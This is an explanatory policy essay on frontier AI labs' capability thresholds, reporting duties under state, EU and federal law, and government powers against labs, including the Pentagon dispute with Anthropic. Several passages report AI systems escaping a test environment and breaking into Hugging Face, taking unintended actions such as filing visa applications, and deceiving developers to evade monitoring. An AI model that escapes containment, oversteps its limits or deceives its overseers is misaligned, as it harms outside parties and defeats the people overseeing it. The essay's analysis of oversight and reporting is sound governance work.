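# Does fear of government takeover discourage AI labs from reporting dangerous capabilities?

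## What a capability threshold is and who has to be told

Frontier labs develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. They test their models for dangerous abilities, and many have published policies that set capability thresholds. A capability threshold is a stated level of ability, such as enough to give real help in making a biological weapon, at which the policy calls for stronger safeguards or a report. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the nonprofit model evaluator METR, lists twelve developers with such policies. The labs write the policies, run the tests and judge the results, mostly without oversight from a regulator.

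Governments have started to ask labs for the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. A government that learns a model is dangerous can bar the lab from offering it to customers or, at the extreme, take control of the lab. A lab that expects this may have a motive to test less thoroughly or to report less than it knows. Whether labs act on that motive is an open question, and answering it requires knowing which decisions are left to the lab and whom the law requires it to tell.

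### One test result, five decisions

Imagine a frontier lab that has almost finished training a model. Under the lab's policy, a model crosses a capability threshold if it can give real help to a novice who wants to make a known biological weapon. Nobody can test that directly, so the lab asks the model a hundred questions about virology experiments that have gone wrong. It decided in advance that 60 correct answers would be cause for alarm. On the first run, the model gets 48. When the staff let it reason at length and keep the best of ten attempts at each question, it gets 66.

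A lab first has to decide whether to test a model at all. That decision is almost automatic for a flagship release, but it takes judgment for the versions in between. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, the company assesses a new frontier model before its first release to outside users. It repeats the full assessment for a later version only if staff judge that the model has gained enough ability to undermine the earlier case for safety. Models that only the lab's own employees use are a harder case, because a test tied to release does not cover them.

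Test results also depend on elicitation, the effort a lab puts into drawing out the most a model can do. The gap between 48 and 66 in the example is an elicitation gap, and such gaps can be large. A model that solves a task one time in five will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰, about 89%. A tester who allows one attempt would record 20%, but the 89% matters more for an attacker who can make ten attempts and recognize a working answer. In an October 2024 entry in the public log of changes to its safety policy, Anthropic (2026) conceded that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as taking the best of several attempts or prompting the model to reason step by step. The company thought the risk of a substantial underestimate was low. In the same entry, it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that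 staff would not rush the elicitation, which improves each test but leaves longer periods without one.

Someone then has to interpret the result, deciding whether the score is 48 or 66 and how much a written quiz reveals about what a novice could do in a laboratory. Google concedes that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". The company sets "alert thresholds", test results that trigger a closer look some distance before the real threshold. If the closer look suggests that the dangerous capability is still remote, staff may move the alert threshold. That is sensible when the original alert threshold was a guess, but it is also the step at which a lab could most easily avoid raising an alarm if it wanted to.

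At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the senior people who decide whether to declare the threshold crossed are also responsible for the product schedule. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer make the final call on whether a risk assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. The board and the trust must approve the assessment only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose the risk anyway. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the process. Google leaves the decision to what it calls the appropriate governance function.

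The last choice is whom to tell, and when. The options include the lab's own staff, the public, a state office, the European Commission and the federal government. Anthropic commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It also commits to publishing a separate analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks, from misalignment or from automated AI research, than any it has already analyzed in public. Google "aims" to inform government authorities when a model has reached a critical level and poses an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". That aim does not cover a model that has reached the same level but has safeguards Google considers adequate.

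These decisions can fail in two ways. Poor choices about testing and elicitation lead to under-detection, where the lab never finds the dangerous capability because it tested weakly, late or not at all. Poor choices about what to declare and whom to tell lead to under-reporting, where the lab knows about the capability but stays silent, delays or understates it. Interpreting the result can lead to either failure. A team that believes the 66 but reports the 48 has under-reported, while a team that looks at both scores and sincerely concludes that quiz questions prove little has, at worst, under-detected.

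Under-reporting and under-detection look the same from outside, because in both cases the lab's safety report puts the model below the threshold. Under-reporting leaves a mismatch between internal documents and public statements, which an auditor, a court or a whistleblower can find. Under-detection leaves no mismatch because nobody ever produced the higher result. A law against false statements therefore applies to the lab that hides the 66 but not to the lab that stopped at 48.

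### How three labs define the line

Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons can be compared most closely, because all three companies have one. Anthropic sets its lower threshold at AI systems that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain, and then use, chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. It gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background. A model reaches OpenAI's lower level, called High, by providing "meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Counterfactual means compared with the tools available in 2021. A model reaches Google's Critical Capability Level when it "provides low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", with additional expected harm at a severe scale. Uplift is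 the extra help a person gets, which Google measures against a world without generative AI.

The three definitions describe roughly the same danger but could classify the same model differently. Google's depends on expected harm, and therefore on how many people would try to cause it as well as what the model can do. OpenAI's depends on whether the novice succeeds. Each definition includes a qualifier ("significantly", "meaningful" or "severe"), and no test score settles whether a model meets it. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed its threshold. Its threshold for automated AI research is more quantitative. A model crosses it if it could replace the company's whole research staff at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress runs at double the expected rate and automation plausibly explains much of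 the doubling. The second test still requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been otherwise.

What a lab must do after a model crosses a threshold also varies, which matters for any theory about motives. OpenAI requires strong safeguards before it deploys a model that reaches its High level. At the Critical level, above High, it also requires safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified them. In April 2026, Google added a lower tier, the Tracked Capability Level, for significant but not severe harm. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it will do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it no longer promises to meet the industry-wide standard alone. Its stated reason is that the world may be less safe if a careful lab pauses while others continue. As a result, crossing some of Anthropic's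 thresholds now commits the company to less than it did under the earlier policy.

### What "cannot rule out" means

Threshold definitions cover more than tests can measure, so labs often can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Failing a test is fairly good evidence that a model is below the threshold, because a model that fails the easy parts of a dangerous task even under strong elicitation will very probably fail the whole task. Passing is much weaker evidence that it is above, because the test leaves out some of what makes the real task hard. When a model passes most of the tests a lab can devise, the lab can't show that it is above or below the threshold, and usually says that it "cannot rule out" the capability.

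In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for its unreleased model Astra. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws, of every severity, "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that fell short of stricter security controls, and added monitoring across all of the model's uses as an agent. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in one form of training and promised a revision of the Preparedness Framework. On September 1, after further evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra*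 reported that Astra had met the threshold, making it the first model the company had put at that level.

For OpenAI, then, the phrase marked a temporary status that already triggered burdensome precautions. Google has built it into one of its definitions. A model reaches Google's tracked level for stealth and situational awareness when it is good enough at reasoning about its own circumstances and evading basic oversight that "we cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". Under that wording, a model reaches the level when Google fails to show that it is safe. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the company's threshold for AI research, but that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model.

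The phrase "cannot rule out" describes a lab's evidence as much as its model. A lab can reach it through thorough testing with alarming results or through thin testing that settled nothing, so outsiders learn little from it unless the lab also explains how thoroughly it tested. The phrase also makes under-reporting harder to define, because under-reporting presupposes that the lab knows something, and it is unclear whether a lab that cannot rule out a capability knows of it. The imaginary lab with its 48 and its 66 could plausibly say it does not. That answer would no longer help the lab if the duty to tell began at "cannot rule out" instead of at "reached", although a lab could then try to avoid the duty by ruling capabilities out too readily.

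### What state law asks for

The law applies only to the last of the five decisions, and only in some places. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research group GovAI, notes that the labs' voluntary frameworks served as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. But the legal duties don't simply copy the labs' thresholds, so a lab can cross its own threshold without triggering a legal duty. The labs also document the legal duties separately. OpenAI (2026) introduced a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices line up with California and EU requirements, while the Preparedness Framework remained the basis for its own decisions. Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning in its scaling policy and handles the statutory definitions elsewhere.

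Unlike a duty to report incidents, a duty to report capabilities begins when a lab learns what its model can do, even if nothing has gone wrong. The imaginary lab has a worrying score but no incident, so only a duty to report capabilities can apply to it.

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, contains some of both. Its heavier duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework that includes the thresholds they have set for themselves, and summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they deploy a new frontier model. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months. These are loose capability duties. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*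 that the statute doesn't specify what information about internal models the summaries should contain. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*), which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold.

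The imaginary lab should therefore disclose its score of 66, in some summarized form, when it releases the model or when its next quarterly summary is due. How prominently the score appears depends on the lab. The statute does not require labs to report a particular score, or a "cannot rule out" finding, within days.

The duty to report incidents has firmer deadlines but a much narrower scope. A California developer has 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, sets the limit at 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has its own reporting law, SB 315. According to *When Reporting an AI Security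 Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), all three states define a critical incident identically.

The definition has four branches. Theft of or tampering with a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) counts if it results in death or bodily injury. Loss of control over a model counts on the same condition. A catastrophic risk counts once it has caused actual harm, and "catastrophic" means more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. Only the fourth branch requires no actual harm. It covers a model that has used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, but only if this happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

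Arnold and Llerena applied the definition to the breach of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and concluded that even this arguably required no report. Their main objection is that the definition depends on facts that usually become clear only after an investigation, such as whether a model really deceived anyone or whether an episode points to catastrophe, while an incident report is supposed to provide the facts needed to start one. They would widen the trigger to cover unexpected events and signs of advanced ability in biology or cybersecurity. A state office that receives every odd test result may learn to ignore them all. But the reports that current law requires contain little more than a date and a brief summary, so a wider trigger would add little work for labs, and Arnold and Llerena would keep the narrow categories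 for more burdensome disclosures. They also warn that if reporting is tied to risk assessments that have no minimum standards, a lab can reduce what it has to report by assessing less.

Even a full report may not be shared widely, because some of the state laws restrict what officials may pass on from companies' internal-use assessments. Arnold and Llerena imagine an Illinois agency holding a finding important to national security that it cannot share, so the federal government, which would have to act on it, never learns of it.

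### What the European Union asks for

European law comes closer to a true duty to report capabilities. Under the EU's AI Act, a company must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a general-purpose model meets the test for "systemic risk", or after the company knows that it will. The Act presumes that a model meets the test if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Weak testing, in biology for example, does not change that figure, and a lab cannot easily be vague about how much computing it bought. The first notice therefore depends very little on the lab's judgment, but it also gives the Commission very little information about what the model can do.

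The details are in the Code of Practice, which companies can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories give the Commission's AI Office a model report by the time they place a model on the European market, with their evaluation results and their reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, which Charnock and colleagues quote, they also describe how they have used the model and expect to use it, including to develop and oversee other models. If the imaginary lab had signed, it would have to include the biology test and its results, but it would still write the report itself and choose how to present the 48 and the 66.

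The Code's deadline for reporting a serious incident is two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, property or the environment. Cybersecurity breaches include the theft of model weights, even if nobody is injured, so the European reporting requirement is broader than the American states'. The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on August 2, 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in turnover could be fined up to $300 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

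The AI Office can also demand documents and run its own evaluations under Articles 91 and 92 of the Act. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense and security think tank RUSI, observes that labs are reluctant to give the Office access because it is a regulator. This at least hints that what a recipient can do with information affects how willingly labs share it.

### The federal channels

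Merken and Scarcella, writing for Reuters in September 2026, found no general federal duty in the United States to disclose dangerous model behavior or alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused concrete harm. Securities rules require a listed company to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of determining that it is material to investors. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its product is. But a lab that finds an alarming capability in a test, with no breach and no investor impact, may have no clear obligation to tell the public. Three federal channels have nevertheless opened since June, though all depend heavily on cooperation.

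Executive Order 14409, which President Trump issued on June 2, 2026, sets up a voluntary 30-day review of very capable models before release. The government sees the model before anyone else outside the lab. Forrest (2026) explains in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* that a model that meets certain benchmarks becomes a "covered frontier model", and its developer then works with the government and selected "trusted partners" on securing critical infrastructure. When she wrote, at the end of June, the government had not yet developed the benchmarks and planned to classify them. RUSI contrasts this secrecy with the EU, where the power to examine a model rests on a published statute.

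There are decent reasons to keep the threshold secret. A public list of the most worrying cyber tasks would help attackers, and a lab that does not know the exact test cannot train its model to land just below the threshold. But secrecy also means that outsiders cannot check whether a lab that skipped the preview should have taken part. The preview is voluntary, but the government offering it also holds compulsory powers, and a lab deciding whether to bring in its model has to guess whether the government will use those powers.

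In October, the White House's new AI task force declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. The declaration came after Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions during testing, including filing 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that the task force, named the Super Intelligence Force after the administration's term for AI, assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a reporting process. A day later, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the National Security Agency issued voluntary practices for handling incidents that occur while companies train and evaluate AI agents.

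Under those practices, a "control incident" occurs when an agent does something significant that nobody told it to do and breaks limits or safeguards set by its operator, even if nobody outside the company is affected. The agencies also want to hear about near-misses, which are events that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident without becoming one. This is much broader than the state definition of a critical safety incident. The visa applications look like a control incident, as Hoefer notes, but they injured nobody, so under state law they could count only through the deception branch. However, the broader definition appears in voluntary guidance, while the state definition is backed by fines. The task force's demand for immediate disclosure falls somewhere between the two, because it is worded as an obligation but a task force cannot create a statutory duty by announcing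 one. The demand also concerns incidents, so it does not obviously cover a high test score when no incident has occurred.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on September 29, 2026, includes deadlines for the companies to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors. Of the federal measures, it has the best chance of reducing under-detection. An auditor with access to test plans could ask the imaginary lab why it allowed one attempt per question on the first run and ten on the next, and which score it meant to report.

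## What a government can do to a lab with a dangerous model

The US government can respond to a dangerous model in at least six ways, ranging from asking for a delay to seizing the company. In 2026 it used three of them against frontier labs and threatened a fourth. Most of the six are forms of exclusion, which bar a lab or model from customers, contracts or countries but leave ownership alone. Only the most severe are takeovers, in which the government seizes a lab or its models, or compels the owners so fully that they lose real control. None of these powers requires a capability report, but a report could give officials a reason to use any of them.

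| Power | Trigger | What the owner loses | Compensation | Court review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal request | Officials ask; there is no legal test | Time and sales, if the lab agrees | None | Almost none, because the lab consented |
| Procurement exclusion | A written finding of supply-chain risk | Government contracts and some work through contractors | None | Available, by a route that depends on the statute |
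| Export controls | A judgment that foreign access threatens security or foreign policy | Foreign customers, and sometimes foreign employees' access | None | Narrow |
| Defense Production Act order | The President's judgment that the order serves national defense | The choice of whom to serve first, and perhaps on what terms | The price of the goods or services | Mainly whether the order exceeds the Act |
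| Secrecy order | An agency's opinion that publishing an invention might harm security | The right to publish, and the patent while the order lasts | Provable damages | An appeal to the Commerce Secretary, then a suit over compensation |
| Seizure | A lawful decision to take property for public use | Ownership or control | Fair market value | Whether the government had authority, then the price |

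### How the six powers work

A government can easily ask a lab to delay a release, and a request gives the lab no order to challenge. According to the newsletter Roko's Basilisk, OpenAI agreed in June 2026, at the administration's request, to limit its launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners vetted by the government. Labs take such requests seriously because the officials making them have stronger powers they could use.

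Two statutes let the government exclude a supplier from procurement. Section 3252 of the military code (2010) lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its national security systems if "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert them. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 covers more agencies and defines risk more broadly. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, explained that section 4713 requires an agency head to find in writing that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The supplier normally gets notice and a chance to respond first, but the agency head can postpone both by citing an urgent security interest. The supplier then has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit.

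Until 2026 the government had barely used either law. Endrias and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic Designation Won't Survive First Contact with Legal System*, found one publicly reported case, a September 2025 order against Acronis, a Swiss cybersecurity firm with reported Russian ties. They knew of no American company that had received such a designation.

Under export controls, the Commerce Department decides which products and technologies need a license before they leave the country. The rules can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, so a control on a model can affect the lab's own foreign staff. Congress exempted most of these decisions from the usual review of agency action, so a lab challenging one in court has to argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its authority. In June 2026, the department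 applied export controls to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the President put government orders ahead of a company's other orders, though the company still gets paid. It is less clear what the Act can force a lab to supply, because the Commerce Department's rules let a company reject a priority order for something it doesn't supply. A lab could argue that it has never made a model without safeguards. That argument is strong if the safeguards are part of the model's training, since the lab would have to train a new version, but weaker if they exist only in a contract, because the government would then be ordering the same model on different terms.

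The government can also use the Act to compel disclosure. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, relied on it to make developers report safety test results. The government could therefore use the same law to make a lab report a dangerous capability and then supply the model that has it.

Secrecy orders are poorly suited to frontier models. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office can order an inventor to keep a patent application secret, for up to a year at a time, if an agency believes that publication might harm national security. The Act doesn't cover a lab that never applies for a patent on its model weights. The Atomic Energy Act, however, restricts information about nuclear weapon design no matter who produced it, so a lab whose model generated such information might be unable to publish the test result lawfully.

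The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Even if it pays, the government needs legal authority to seize the property. When President Truman seized the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled that he had no power to do so without authorization from Congress. A lab's owners could make the same argument today, and if they lost, they could still sue over the amount of compensation.

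### How the Pentagon dispute with Anthropic began

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began over limits on military use, not over a capability report, and nobody accused the company of hiding what its models could do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which heard half of the case, set out the history in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

Defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded the company an agreement worth up to $200 million. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, said the company's training and testing had not shown Claude to be safe for either.

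At a meeting on February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5:00 p.m. on February 27 to accept the Pentagon's terms. If it refused, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since they treat the same company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

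Anthropic refused, and on the afternoon of February 27 Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later and added that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. This ban threatened far more than the Pentagon contract because, as Endrias and Rozenshtein pointed out, Amazon and Google are Pentagon contractors and also supply the cloud computing that Anthropic runs on. The government can therefore destroy a lab without taking it over, by forbidding contractors to do business with it.

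The Pentagon kept negotiating anyway. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei that "we are very close here".

### Two courts, two answers

Because the Pentagon acted under both procurement statutes, Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin provisionally blocked the measures in the spring, then ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on August 27. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticizing it, and had denied the company a hearing beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet section 3252's definition of a supply-chain risk. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It had also changed its explanation, warning first that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation and later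 that the company might deliver a poisoned update. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic could not reach a model after delivery. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the section 4713 exclusion 2–1 on September 25. The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a security risk, because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. It rejected the free-speech claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, regardless of what the company had said about regulating AI.

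The courts disagreed partly because the statutes are worded differently. Section 3252 refers to an adversary, while section 4713 covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. But the wording cannot explain why one court saw retaliation and the other saw an ordinary dispute over terms. The courts also weighed the harm differently. When the D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the exclusion, it described a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In California, Anthropic presented unrebutted evidence that restoring all the measures would cut its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

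Anthropic therefore remains excluded from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work on them. The California ruling went against the broader measures, which were the government-wide ban and the ban on all business with contractors. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The petition was still pending in late November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to agree, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Endrias and Rozenshtein had predicted in March that the designation would not survive in court. They were right about section 3252, but so far the Pentagon has won under the other statute.

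### What other labs could infer

The dispute did not involve a dangerous capability, but a lab deciding whether to report one could still draw several lessons from it. The most obvious is that the government can act much faster than the courts. The designation was announced three days after the ultimatum, and the D.C. Circuit took another seven months to rule. Even a lab that expects to win in court would have to stay in business until the ruling.

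A lab might also worry that its own safety documents could be used against it. The D.C. Circuit majority drew on statements by Anthropic's executives about how they train Claude to follow principles and refuse certain tasks. Anthropic presents this training as a safety measure, but the majority treated it as evidence that the model might not perform as the military intended. A report that a model can deceive its operators or evade oversight would be more alarming. However, Section 4713 concerns what a person might do to a product, so it does not clearly cover a model that misbehaves on its own.

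The ruling probably reaches beyond Anthropic. In its rehearing petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the decision gives the Defense Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive. Anthropic is a party to the case, but CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, made a similar complaint. Its *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warned of greater uncertainty for contractors. Employees of rival labs OpenAI and Google also filed a brief supporting Anthropic, in their personal capacities.

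Events in the spring of 2026 gave labs more reason to fear openly defying the government than disclosing a powerful capability, although the June export controls complicate that picture. In April, while the litigation was under way, Anthropic briefed senior officials on its new Mythos model before offering it to anyone outside the company. The California court's order describes subsequent talks about collaboration and cites news reports that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model. The disclosure brought Anthropic closer to the government, which had expelled it for refusing a contract term.

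OpenAI's experience supports this reading. The day after Hegseth's announcement, OpenAI disclosed its own contract for classified work and claimed limits much like those Anthropic had insisted on. Endrias and Rozenshtein caution that the published terms may amount to little more than "all lawful use". If so, the Pentagon punished a lab only for insisting on limits that the Pentagon couldn't change. A lab that drew this lesson would avoid vetoing government uses, but it would have no particular reason to test less or hide results.

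### Porcaro's argument for a cheap seizure

None of these measures transferred ownership. The obvious obstacle to taking ownership is cost, since Anthropic was seeking a valuation of $1.4 trillion when it prepared to list its shares in November 2026. Porcaro (2026) argues in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?* that the government might pay much less, because it could take control of the company without taking most of its value.

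Porcaro gives the example of a company with 100 million shares worth $2 each. Buying them all would cost the government $200 million, but it needs only a majority to choose the directors, so it could take 51 million shares for $102 million and still run the company. The remaining shareholders might sue, claiming that the government had effectively taken their property too, though Porcaro thinks their case would be weaker if the business carried on much as before.

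In that example, each share carries one vote and an equal claim on profits. At Anthropic, voting power is almost entirely separate from economic value. A single Class T share lets the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint a majority of the board. A single Class F share, owned by a company that belongs to the founders, carries 50.1% of the voting power. Neither share has any claim to the company's economic value. A government that seized both would control Anthropic and could argue that the shares it took were worth nothing.

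Porcaro doesn't think a court would accept a price of zero, because control of Anthropic is worth something. No one knows how much. If a court put it at 10% of the target valuation, the government would owe $140 billion for two shares. Other shareholders would have trouble claiming more, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors may put its mission ahead of profit, and it has warned investors that the trust may act against their financial interests.

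The argument shows only that one obstacle is smaller than it looks. The government would still need legal authority, which Truman lacked, and Porcaro concedes that a court might be skeptical of such a novel approach. It would also need the staff to stay. The blogger jhallard argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that the knowledge of a handful of researchers can separate a leading lab from a mediocre one. A government can take shares, weights and computers, but it can't make those researchers do good work, and competitors would be eager to hire them.

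Porcaro calls a seizure unlikely any time soon, but one trigger he imagines is a lab getting 90% of the way to an especially dangerous technology. A capability report would reveal that kind of progress. A lab that believed his argument would have a motive to keep quiet about its most alarming results even if it thought the chance of seizure was small, because its founders would lose so much if it happened.

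### Control by degrees

The main alternative view is called soft nationalization. On this view, the government never needs to own a lab because it can get what it wants by adding controls one at a time. It might begin with reporting duties, then place permanent liaisons inside the labs, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at power plants. Later it could require licenses for large training runs, approve customers, or demand a seat on the board. Each step would address a particular security concern. Ownership would be the last resort, because it would remove the competition that gave American labs their lead and would provoke a huge legal and political fight.

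Events in 2026 fit this forecast better than they fit a sudden seizure. Within a few months the government had excluded one lab from military work, restricted two models through export controls and asked another lab to limit a launch. It threatened compulsion first, then dropped the threat and tried to cut Anthropic off from its commercial partners, so its measures did not escalate steadily from mild to severe. Endrias and Rozenshtein called this "something closer to the beginning of a partial nationalization". Their phrase describes the coercion well, but a company expelled from the government's supply chain is in one sense further from state control than it was before.

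Full takeover of a frontier lab therefore looks unlikely in the next few years unless a war or a major attack changes the politics. Further exclusion is likely, since the government has used it repeatedly and one appeals court has approved it. If labs under-report because they fear the government, they probably fear having a release blocked or losing a market more than losing the company. Gradual control could make under-reporting harder, because an official inside a lab could see results that the lab might otherwise leave out of its reports.

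### The argument over public ownership

Some politicians want the government to own part of the labs regardless of what the labs' tests show. On June 2, 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares (Fortune, 2026). A public fund would hold the shares, and Americans would receive dividends, voting rights and seats on company boards. Sanders argues that the fund would share the wealth AI creates and let the government block decisions that could harm the public. If Anthropic is valued at $1.4 trillion, its shareholders would hand over $700 billion in stock and get nothing for it, so it matters whether a court would treat the transfer as a tax or a taking.

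Trump has a looser idea, a "partnership" that would pay part of the companies' profits to Americans. Ma (2026) reports in *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’* that officials have discussed voluntary share transfers with AI executives, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who first raised the idea with Trump in early 2025. At least one lab leader was willing to invite the government in as a shareholder, so labs may not all fear every form of state ownership.

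In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that both labs began with promises to serve humanity and then gave in to commercial pressure, and that public models could serve democratic values. Their case for nationalizing the labs depends on the markets rejecting them. The argument is serious, but its weak point is the assumption that a government in control of the models would serve those values.

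Opponents dispute that assumption. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, warned in June that government ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" and that officials could use AI to watch citizens and enforce ideological conformity. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argued that the Sanders and Trump proposals both risk turning AI policy into a means of state control. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* describes the main danger as AI "aligned with political power". The Pentagon dispute lends these warnings some support, because the terms the government wanted removed included limits on surveillance.

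Sacks also blamed the labs, complaining that AI executives had hyped the technology's risks without explaining its benefits. He wrote that "the chickens are coming home to roost", and added that he could "almost support" the Sanders bill as a "stupidity tax". The example he gave, according to Ma's report, was the executives' predictions of mass job losses. He was not talking about test results or reports to the government, so his remark is at most indirect evidence that reporting a dangerous capability invites nationalization. Porcaro addresses that possibility more directly when he asks what would happen if the government finally believed the companies' warnings about the danger of their work.

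A lab could not escape the Sanders tax by under-reporting dangerous capabilities, because the tax depends on the company's size. Fear of the tax might make executives sound less alarming in public, but it gives them little reason to weaken a biology test.

### A bill that connects testing to nationalization

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would create a testing program in the Department of Energy for models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the figure at which the European Union presumes systemic risk. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over code, training data and model weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without complying, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

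Section 5(b)(8) of the bill would have the program develop options for government oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", to prevent or manage artificial superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise". The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people at most mental tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. Within 360 days of enactment, the Energy Secretary would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight that draws on the test results, and update it every year. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

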